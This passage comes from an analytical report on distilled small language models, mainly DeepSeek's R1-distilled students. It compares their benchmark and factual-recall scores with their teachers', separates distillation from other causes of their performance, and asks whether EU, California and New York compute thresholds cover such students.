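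The correction assumes that a model picks evenly among the options when it can't solve a question. Some models score below chance. Gemma 3 1B scored 19.2% on the same test, perhaps because it often failed to give a valid answer. AIME needs no correction because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right.

A student's share of its teacher's score is also misleading when both scores are near the maximum. By DeepSeek's figures, the 32B student scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and R1 scored 97.3%, so the student reached 97% of its teacher's score but made about twice as many mistakes (5.7% compared with 2.7%). Error rates are therefore more informative than shares on an easy test.

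### Exams held after the student's release

Test questions can leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. For DeepSeek's student, this could have happened in Alibaba's pre-training or in the 800,000 samples. An exam held after the release rules out both, because the published weights cannot change. DeepSeek released the student about three weeks before the two AIME exams of 2025, which took place on 6 and 12 February according to *USA* (2026), a paper on distillation for AI agents.

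Such a check is needed because *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. The researchers test models on new mathematics contests, close to the date each is held. Each model answers every question four times with its developer's recommended settings, and the researchers review suspicious answers by hand. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reproduces *MathArena*'s results for the first half of 2025, including contests run by Harvard and MIT (HMMT), Brown (BRUMO) and Stanford (SMT).

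| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT (%) | BRUMO (%) | SMT (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 80.8 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
| 32B student | 60.0 | 33.3 | 68.3 | 60.4 | 55.5 |
| 70B student | 55.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 60.8 | 54.0 |
| 14B student | 49.2 | 31.7 | 68.3 | 54.7 | 51.0 |

The students did well on these tests. The 32B model kept 86% of R1's average on problems that neither could have seen, and it cost a sixth as much to run. It trailed R1 by 10 points on AIME 2025, compared with 7.2 points on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's own tests. If leaked questions had been the main reason for its high score on AIME 2024, the gap should have widened much more. This only rules out leaks that helped the student more than R1, because leaks that helped both would barely affect the gap.

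The 32B student was further behind the frontier than behind its teacher, R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek reports 75% for R1 and 80% for o1 on a 15-problem AIME exam from 2025. That would put the student some 15 to 20 points behind o1 on new problems, although the two groups ran different tests.

The student's distance from R1 also depends on who measures it. On AIME 2025, Wu and colleagues found a gap of 16.5 points, and Balunovic and colleagues found one of 10. Artificial Analysis found a gap of 5, judging by scores that appear in LLMBase's *R1 Distill Qwen 32B* and Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 (Jan ’25)*. The test has only 30 problems, so some of this variation is chance, but evaluation settings matter too. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) uses DeepSeek's Qwen students to study how test design can lead developers to overstate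 their models' reasoning.

New exams don't exist for every subject. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took another approach in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). METR ran DeepSeek-V3 on the original GPQA Diamond, on a version that o1 had paraphrased, and on 18 questions from a separate set that the test's creators had picked at random. A model that had memorized the wording would probably do worse on the paraphrases. Each of the 18 questions is worth 5.6 points, so they can reveal only severe contamination.

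### Skills outside the teacher's samples

A 2023 experiment shows how a student can look better than it is. At the time, developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claiming near parity with ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

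The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

Training on a narrow subject worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same base model on about 6,000 generated examples that resembled Natural Questions, it reached 27%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap. They concluded that imitation can transfer a specific skill, but matching a teacher broadly takes an enormous, varied dataset or a better base model. DeepSeek's students fit this pattern, since their best-known gains are in mathematics and programming, which make up most of their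 training text.

#### Factual recall

Students' clearest weakness is factual knowledge. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several reasoning models with the models they started from, or with the nearest version the researchers could run. They tested the models on SimpleQA, which uses questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and on TriviaQA, which has easier ones. Another AI model graded the answers.

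| Model | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 64.1 |
| 32B student | 7.4 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning without a teacher | 5.9 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 | 74.1 |
| 70B student | 16.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 63.2 |
| 8B student | 3.9 | 47.2 |

The 32B student reaches 91% of R1's score on AIME 2024 but only 26% of its score on SimpleQA. The base model already scored 18.8 points below R1 on SimpleQA, so most of that gap existed before distillation. The student learned a way of reasoning from R1's samples, but not the facts that the much larger model had stored.

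Other kinds of training besides distillation also weaken recall. The same base model lost more recall after reinforcement learning without a teacher than after distillation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested R1 and QwQ-32B on six sets of questions requiring long factual answers. Both made many more false claims than comparable models without reasoning training. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found the same pattern in R1, QwQ-32B and four of DeepSeek's students on three other tests.

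Multiple-choice tests can miss this loss. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that one model's TriviaQA score fell from 65.0% to 44.0% after specialized fine-tuning, while its score on the multiple-choice MMLU held steady. The model could still recognize many facts it no longer produced unaided. A student's MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that the student will answer an open question correctly.

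#### Pruned students

UniComp found an apparently opposite pattern: compression preserved knowledge but weakened reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues compared seven ways of compressing models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on more than 40 datasets. For each skill, they averaged the share of the original model's score that the compressed model kept.

| Skill | Minitron, width-pruned (%) | Minitron, depth-pruned (%) | Low-Rank Clone (%) |
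|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 92 | 92 |
| Reasoning | 61 | 47 | 57 |
| Several languages and cultures | 65 | 66 | 94 |
| Following instructions | 45 | 49 | 91 |

Low-Rank Clone is another way to derive a smaller student directly from its teacher, in this case the Qwen model. The student kept nearly all of the teacher's ability to follow instructions and work in several languages, so broad losses are not inevitable. But it lost much of the teacher's reasoning ability, and the score on MATH-500 fell from 75.6% to 15.8%.

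All the knowledge tests are multiple choice, so their results don't contradict the evidence on recall. Guessing also raises the reasoning scores. Correcting for it on GPQA Diamond reduces the share of the teacher's score that the width-pruned student keeps from 76% to 3%, which lowers the student's reasoning average from 61% to 37%.

Pruning may not explain all of the loss, because the student may have missed instruction training that its comparison model had received. The original Llama model scored 76.8% on GSM8K in von Rad and colleagues' study, which generally used versions with instruction training. The parent scored only 48.6% in NVIDIA's tests, but that figure appears to be for the version without instruction training.

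#### A wider set of tests for DeepSeek's student

LLMBase and Dataconomy list Artificial Analysis scores, which allow a broader comparison of the 32B student and R1. The table restores the decimal points missing from some scores on Dataconomy's page.

| Test | 32B student (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37.6 | 35.7 |
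| GPQA Diamond | 61.5 | 70.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 22.9 | 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.0 | 61.7 |
| Reasoning over long documents | 9.7 | 52.3 |

The student is close to its teacher in mathematics and slightly ahead on SciCode, but well behind on following instructions and handling long documents. LLMBase lists its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, as only 32,768 tokens, so some of the documents may not fit. That would lower the long-document score even if the student reasoned well, though the result is just as bad for someone who needs long documents analysed.

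The LiveCodeBench result is harder to explain, because programming was one of the subjects in the samples. R1 scores four points lower here than in DeepSeek's own figures, and the student scores 30 points lower. Newer problems or a tighter limit on answer length could have lowered the student's score more than R1's. Until someone finds the cause, DeepSeek's score for the student is weak evidence that it was near the frontier in programming.

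#### Unfamiliar problems

A student's behavior on unfamiliar problems depends partly on its teacher's. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from a science model of the same size, and its score on the target tasks rose from 19.3% to 31.3%. The researchers also tried specializing the teacher further before distillation. With ordinary fine-tuning, both the teacher and its student did very well on the target tasks and badly on other problems. A gentler method improved performance on the target tasks less, but the student kept most of its ability on other problems.

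Testing the teacher outside its specialty can show where the student is likely to fail. The student still needs testing too, because it can lose skills that its teacher kept.

### Long tasks and dangerous abilities

None of these tests shows whether a model could help with a serious attack or work for hours without supervision. OpenAI (2024) rated o1's risks on a scale from low to critical before releasing it, and its rules allowed deployment only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. A tester would need to run comparable tests on a student before calling it near the frontier in the sense that matters for safety law.

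For DeepSeek, the published evidence is mostly about the teacher, R1. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 did slightly better than o1-preview on tasks that require acting autonomously, which put it roughly at the frontier of September 2024. R1 was only marginally better than V3. On AI research tasks, METR had found V3 about level with Claude 3 Opus and well behind o1. So R1 matched o1 on AIME 2024 but trailed the frontier by about four months on autonomous work. METR's report covers only R1, so it is not evidence that the 32B student has the same level of autonomy.

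Epoch AI also lists METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. It is 27 minutes for R1, 39 minutes for o1 and about 21 minutes for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A small experiment suggests how much a student might lose on unfamiliar work. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter student that learned from 37 of its teacher's successful attempts. On 44 tasks unlike those the student had trained on, the teacher solved 20 in one try. The student solved 9 on one run and 11 on another, about half as many. Counting tasks it solved on either run raises the student's score to 70% of the teacher's, but this gives the student two tries and the teacher one.

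The training recipe made a large difference to the student's score. On 18 other hard tasks, the student succeeded 44% of the time when its training examples contained up to 1,500 characters of reasoning, but only 17% of the time when they contained up to 3,000. A poor score may therefore reflect a badly chosen recipe, and a later developer could do much better with the same teacher.

Safety behavior also needs its own tests. Von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation, across 17 combinations of model and compression method, between how much performance a compressed model kept and how much safety. Their safety tests included whether the model refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to bypass those refusals. A student that does worse than its teacher on exams could therefore still be easier to misuse.

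### The gap in months

A student's lag is the time between the date when the frontier first reached the student's score and the student's release. Unlike differences in points, lags can be compared across tests. On GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, the 32B student scored above o1-mini and below o1. The frontier therefore passed the student's level between 12 September and 17 December 2024, which makes the lag between one and four months. On LiveBench the student scored below o1-mini, so it was more than four months behind.

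For models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier's average rate of progress gives another estimate of how far a model is behind. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gap corresponds to about 26 days of progress. The 32B student has no score on the index. Epoch AI publishes curves that link index scores to expected results on single tests, but using the student's mathematics results to infer a general score would assume that it does comparably well on other kinds of tasks, which still needs testing.

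| Model | Released | Index score | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan. 2025 | 139 | 1 to 4 months |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr. 2025 | 134 | About 7 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 141 | About 5 months |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dec. 2025 | 152 | About 4 months |

The first three estimates use the release dates of OpenAI's models, which scored 135 (o1-mini), 134 (o1-preview) and 141 (o1) on Epoch AI's index. The estimate for Gemini 3 Flash instead divides its five-point gap to the leading model at the time by the frontier's average yearly gain. The two methods can disagree by a couple of months because the frontier advances in jumps. For example, Maverick was seven months behind by release dates but nine by the average rate. Epoch AI also revises its scores, and another edition of the index gives o1 almost 143.

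The lag varies with the task here too. The updated R1 equalled o1 on the index, but its time horizon was 31 minutes, shorter than o1's 39. In a later preliminary evaluation, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as good at autonomous work as the frontier models of late 2024.

These lags are for small or open models in general, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation. Maverick had a teacher, but R1 got most of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, and Google has not said outright how it trained Gemini 3 Flash. The figures are also from 2025 and may not hold for students released now.

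### When to call a student near-frontier

A useful definition of "close to the frontier" has to specify how much of the frontier's ability the student has matched. The six-month limit below is a judgment, and a regulator could choose a shorter one for dangerous abilities.

- Near-frontier on one test: an independent tester finds a score that the frontier first reached no more than six months before the student's release.
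- Near-frontier in one domain: the same is true of several tests in that domain, including at least one that appeared after the student's training.
- Broadly near-frontier: the same is true across many domains, including factual recall, long documents, unfamiliar problems and long autonomous tasks.

In January 2025, DeepSeek's 32B student was near-frontier on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. It was probably near-frontier in contest mathematics as a whole, since it stayed fairly close to R1 on new exams, though some of its strength came from thinking at length before answering. It was not broadly near-frontier, given its results on LiveBench, factual questions and long documents. The case for calling Gemini 3 Flash broadly near-frontier is stronger because its index score combines many tests, but a model can have a high average and still be seriously weak on any one of them.

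## Separating distillation from other causes of small-model performance

A student can perform near the frontier for reasons that have little to do with its teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, for example, writes long answers and started from a recent base model that Alibaba had trained on trillions of tokens, some of which other AI models may have written. Before attributing the student's score to distillation, researchers have to rule out these other explanations or at least estimate how much each contributes.

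### Thinking longer before answering

A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so a small model that writes a long answer can do as much arithmetic as a large one that writes a short answer. DeepSeek compared R1, which writes long answers, with GPT-4o, which writes short ones, on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, R1 solved 61.8% of the problems and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on each, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote an average of 711 tokens.

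If the 32B student thinks for as long as R1, one of its answers takes

2 × 32.5 billion × 8,793 ≈ 5.7 × 10^14 FLOP,

about as much as a 400-billion-parameter model would use to write 711 tokens. None of this appears in the student's training compute.

But more tokens alone don't explain the gap. DeepSeek also had GPT-4o answer each contest problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This used more than 11,000 tokens per problem, more than R1 used, but barely raised GPT-4o's score. The vote among 64 answers had similarly added only four points on AIME 2024 (from 9.3% to 13.4%). Separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas a model that has learned to reason can notice a mistake and go back, so it benefits more from extra tokens.

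A distilled student learned to reason at length from its teacher, so forcing it to answer briefly would remove part of what the teacher taught. But reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this without a teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the benefit of early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold saving in training compute on tests such as GPQA and MATH. A fair baseline for a student is therefore another model that reasons at length.

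DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning alone is a baseline for the distilled student. Majority voting over 64 answers raises the baseline's AIME 2024 score from 47.0% to 60.0%, still well below the student's 72.6% with a single answer, so the student's lead is unlikely to come from generating more tokens. But voting uses tokens inefficiently, and longer single answers might have helped the baseline more.

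Hariri and colleagues distinguish three ways of spending compute on a question: extending one answer, combining several finished answers, and searching among unfinished ones. They recommend evaluating the whole procedure, including the prompt, the stopping rule and the token limit. A tester could apply this by running the student and the baseline with the same procedure at several token limits, then comparing their scores at equal average length. The limits need to be generous because hard problems take many more tokens. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so a limit near its average would cut off the answers where long reasoning matters most.

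### Better methods and data over time

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. When a student matches an older model that took more compute, part of the saving may come from general progress between the two releases. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of this yearly saving ranging from 3 to 60 times, which is too wide to use without knowing what each estimate measures.

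The low end comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its finding that, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, two to six times.

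A newer estimate uses capability scores that combine many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score C as

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models in a family share one recipe and differ mainly in compute. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families gave very different values of k, so the plausible range runs from 1 to 50.

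Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of this estimate. Adding them back made no visible difference to the rate, which was a factor of about 5 per year. This is weak evidence that distillation has no effect, because the trend follows the most capable models at each date, which are seldom small students, and developers often don't disclose whether a model had a teacher.

The estimates at the high end measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Aaron Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on Artificial Analysis's index. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16× per year, and a weighted average was about 60×.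 Rates for individual score levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×. Scher's best guess is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Catch-up figures probably already include distillation. Once a strong model exists, others can train small models on its outputs, which Scher names as one reason catch-up may be fast. Epoch AI explains that the teacher's help looks like an improvement in efficiency, because a small model's compute figure excludes its teacher's compute. Scher keeps distilled models in the data because developers will go on using existing models to train new ones. That makes sense for predicting when a capability will take little compute to reach. But subtracting catch-up progress from a student's compute saving to isolate the teacher's contribution also removes some of that contribution.

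Scher checked his result by comparing two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model reasons at length, and Scher notes that it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens. It also uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, and the Qwen team's technical report lists it among the models distilled from larger ones. The tenfold saving reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

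*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It relates the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by the whole field lowered the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. That is a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. Differences between developers could be larger. Microsoft's models used compute 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times more efficiently. The paper lists teacher models, better data and engineering among the possible reasons. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by GPT-4o, so the teacher may account for some of Microsoft's lead, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

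Suppose a student matches an undistilled model that came out a year earlier and took 30 times as much compute to train. Whether the teacher seems to have helped at all can depend on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

| Source of the rate | Yearly saving | Saving left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 | 10 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | About 3.5 | 8.6 |
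| Ho and colleagues | About 6 | 5 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | About 10 | 3 |
| Scher's median | 16 | 1.9 |
| Scher's weighted average | 60 | 0.5 |

The lower rates are safer for judging a teacher's contribution because they are less likely to already include that contribution. However, they can leave out too much. The lowest rate covers only pre-training, so it excludes most of the recent progress in reasoning.

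Rates measured on large models may also be wrong for small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. In one experiment described by Epoch AI, replacing an older type of network with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Yet Mertens and colleagues find that efficiency matters most below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. Both findings could be true if small models have gained more from better data and teachers than from better algorithms.

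Where possible, comparing the student with undistilled models that the same developer released within a few months of it is safer than using yearly rates. Several models are better than one because efficiency varies widely. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after allowing for developer and date.

### Small models trained on far more text

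With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. Loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which is called the compute-optimal ratio. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The standard scaling law shows the trade-off. With N parameters and D training tokens,

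loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. Take A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which are the values from Epoch AI's 2024 re-estimate of this law, rounded. The table compares a model with the size and token count of Llama 3.1 8B with two compute-optimal models trained on the same kind of text. None of the three has a teacher.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above E | FLOP per token written |
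|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.204 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| 33 billion | 0.66 trillion | 20 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.204 | 6.6 × 10^10 |
| 77 billion | 1.55 trillion | 20 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.150 | 1.5 × 10^11 |

The 8B model performs as well as one four times its size, but it took about 5.5 times as much compute to train, where its size alone might suggest a quarter as much. This fits the rough tradeoff in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, where cutting the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten takes ten to a hundred times more training compute.

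DeepSeek's students all started from overtrained bases, so they would perform well for their size even without distillation. The 32B student's base was trained on about 550 tokens per parameter, if Alibaba used its full corpus, and the 1.5B student's base on more than 12,000.

Counting the student's compute instead of its parameters avoids this mistake but can introduce the opposite one. The 77B model has a clearly lower loss than the 8B model, although both were trained with the same compute. An overtrained student that only matches a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute has therefore overcome a disadvantage, and its teacher may have helped more than the tie suggests. The best baseline has the same number of parameters and training tokens as the student. Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law suggests that the student's advantage in loss over this baseline will be small if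 both are trained on enough text.

### Model-written text in the base model

A base model can learn from other models without its developer intending it, as V3-Base may have done from answers generated by OpenAI models in its web data. Such text can distort comparisons between a distilled student and a baseline. If the baseline has already learned from it, the student's lead understates what teachers contribute. If only the student's base model has, some of the gain attributed to the named teacher came from the models that wrote the earlier text.

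DeepSeek ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning worked so well on recent base models because their training data already included long chains of reasoning by models like o1. It repeated the reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
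|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own version | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after reinforcement learning | 22.3 | 18.1 |

The improvement on the 2025 exam is especially useful because Alibaba released the base model before the exam took place, so the model's pre-training data can't have contained the questions. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn to reason at length without examples from an earlier reasoning model.

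The experiment does not show that Qwen2-Math-7B's training data was free of text by ordinary chat models, which had been publicly available for well over a year by then. The instruction-following version also reasons more briefly on each problem, so part of the gain over it may come from longer reasoning rather than new skill. DeepSeek's tables include no version of Qwen2-Math-7B fine-tuned on R1's samples, so the experiment shows what the base model could do without R1, but not how much R1 would have added.

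A stronger test would need an open training corpus. Researchers could train one small base model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the documents that look model-written, then distill both in the same way. Detecting such documents is unreliable, so the safest way to get a clean corpus is to use only text from before chat models became common, but the base model would then also lack newer human-written material.

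When the training corpus is secret, applying the same recipe to an older and a newer base model gives a rough indication of its effect. Ye and colleagues did this with two generations of Qwen, and the newer model had a large lead. Model-written text in its corpus could explain part of that lead, but so could better human-written mathematics.

### A matched comparison

The cleanest way to isolate the teacher is to train one base model twice and change only who wrote the solutions:

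1. Start both versions from the same checkpoint, preferably one whose training data predate the teacher.
2. Give both the same questions. One version learns from the teacher's solutions, the other from correct solutions that the base model wrote itself.
3. Use the same number of training tokens, and solutions of similar length where possible.
4. Test both versions with the same prompts and token limits, on questions that appeared after training.

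The base model will mostly solve the easier questions, so both versions should first train only on questions that the base and the teacher can both solve. A separate run that adds the questions only the teacher solved then shows how much the student gains from a teacher stronger than itself.

No published case discussed so far meets all of these conditions, but four come fairly close.

| Comparison | Teacher's advantage | What doesn't match |
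|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: Qwen2.5-32B with R1's samples or reinforcement learning alone | 25.6 points on AIME 2024 | Training method, questions and compute |
| Qwen team: Qwen3 8B with on-policy distillation or reinforcement learning | 6.8 points on AIME 2024 | Both versions had already learned from teachers |
| NVIDIA: pruned 4B model retrained on the parent's probabilities or on ordinary text | About 13 points on MMLU, 0.2 on HellaSwag | Both versions inherited the parent's weights |
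| Apple: students trained from random weights with or without a teacher | Lower loss at moderate budgets if the teacher already exists, little or none at large ones | Measures loss on web text, not reasoning |

DeepSeek's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of distillation in a student near the frontier. Both versions start from the same base model, so overtraining and hidden text in the base affect both. They also date from about the same time, and the voting results make the number of tokens an unlikely explanation for the gap. The reinforcement-learning version's 47.0% was not unusually low for a 32-billion-parameter model in early 2025, since Alibaba's own QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.0%. But the final QwQ-32B, released within months, scored far higher, so some of the 25.6-point gap may reflect an early and inefficient form of reinforcement learning.

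The missing control would not take much compute. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 solutions in about seven chip-hours. Training a second copy on the base model's own correct solutions would take about as long if those solutions were of similar length, though generating and checking them would take additional time.

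## What a threshold misses when it counts only the student

Distillation lets a model escape a compute threshold when the student has the abilities lawmakers want to catch and was trained with less compute than the threshold, but its teacher was trained with more. For 17 students, the available figures are good enough to check the two compute conditions, at least roughly.

### Seventeen students against the thresholds

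In the table, a pruned model's student-only compute includes its parent's training. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick assume that Meta trained both it and its teacher on 30 trillion tokens, and those for Llama-Nemotron Ultra assume that its parent was trained on 15 trillion. The EU uses thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York use 10^26.

| Student | Student-only compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed | Whole-chain compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed |
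|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.2 × 10^22 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.3 × 10^22 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Minitron 8B and 4B | About 7.5 × 10^23 | 10^23 | About 7.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
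| Gemma 3 12B | 8.5 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Unknown | Unknown |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.7 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | 1.4 × 10^24 | 10^23 | At least 1.4 × 10^24 | At least 10^23 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
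| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 | At least 6.3 × 10^24 | At least 10^23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 10^23, but close to 10^25 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra 253B | 3.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

No known total in the table reaches 10^26 FLOP, even with the teacher's training included. California's and New York's definitions therefore exclude all these students and every teacher whose compute we can estimate, so these cases can't show that distillation kept a model outside the scope of those two laws.

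DeepSeek trained R1 efficiently, using only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Both R1 and the students later distilled from it were therefore below the threshold. People often cite the students as proof that thresholds fail, but R1 is the harder case for anyone defending the EU's. In January 2025 it was only one to four months behind the frontier, and it owed most of its reasoning ability to reinforcement learning, not to a teacher.

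Maverick is the only student in the table that was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP while its teacher was trained with more. But it performed only about as well as its own compute would predict. The closed models, whose training compute is secret, may well include a near-frontier student that is also below the threshold while its teacher is above it.

Ultra is above 10^25 only because its total includes Meta's training of the parent.

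### What the EU, California and New York count

The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, this covers work done before release to make the model more capable. Fine-tuning and producing synthetic data are among the recital's examples, along with pre-training. Distillation therefore counts, and so does the compute a teacher uses to generate training text.

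The recital does not mention training the teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address the reuse of one model to train another. Because the recital only gives examples, someone could argue that the compute used to train a teacher counts toward the student's total if the teacher was built solely to produce that student. The argument would be much weaker for R1, which DeepSeek released as a product in its own right.

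It is also unclear whether running a teacher counts when it only scores text that already exists. This could decide a real case. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on an unnamed teacher's probabilities for 14 trillion tokens, and the student's own pre-training took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher had 276 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than Meta's Behemoth, running it took

2 × 276 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

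which would bring the total to 10^25.

Training compute also affects who has to comply. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used less than a thousandth, and NVIDIA's retraining of Ultra used less than a hundredth. By that rule, neither company became the provider of a new general-purpose model, regardless of how much the models' abilities changed.

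California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an existing foundation model. This is close to counting only the student's compute, since the definition does not mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows California in defining a frontier model by compute above 10^26. Summaries of the act disagree about distillation because the bill changed. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate category for models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, so commentary on that version can mislead someone applying the amended definition.

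Researchers disagree about what compute the laws should count. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone. They argue that scaling laws describe only pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to measure the compute again each time. They accept that later improvements can raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they would allow for this when setting the threshold and testing the model.

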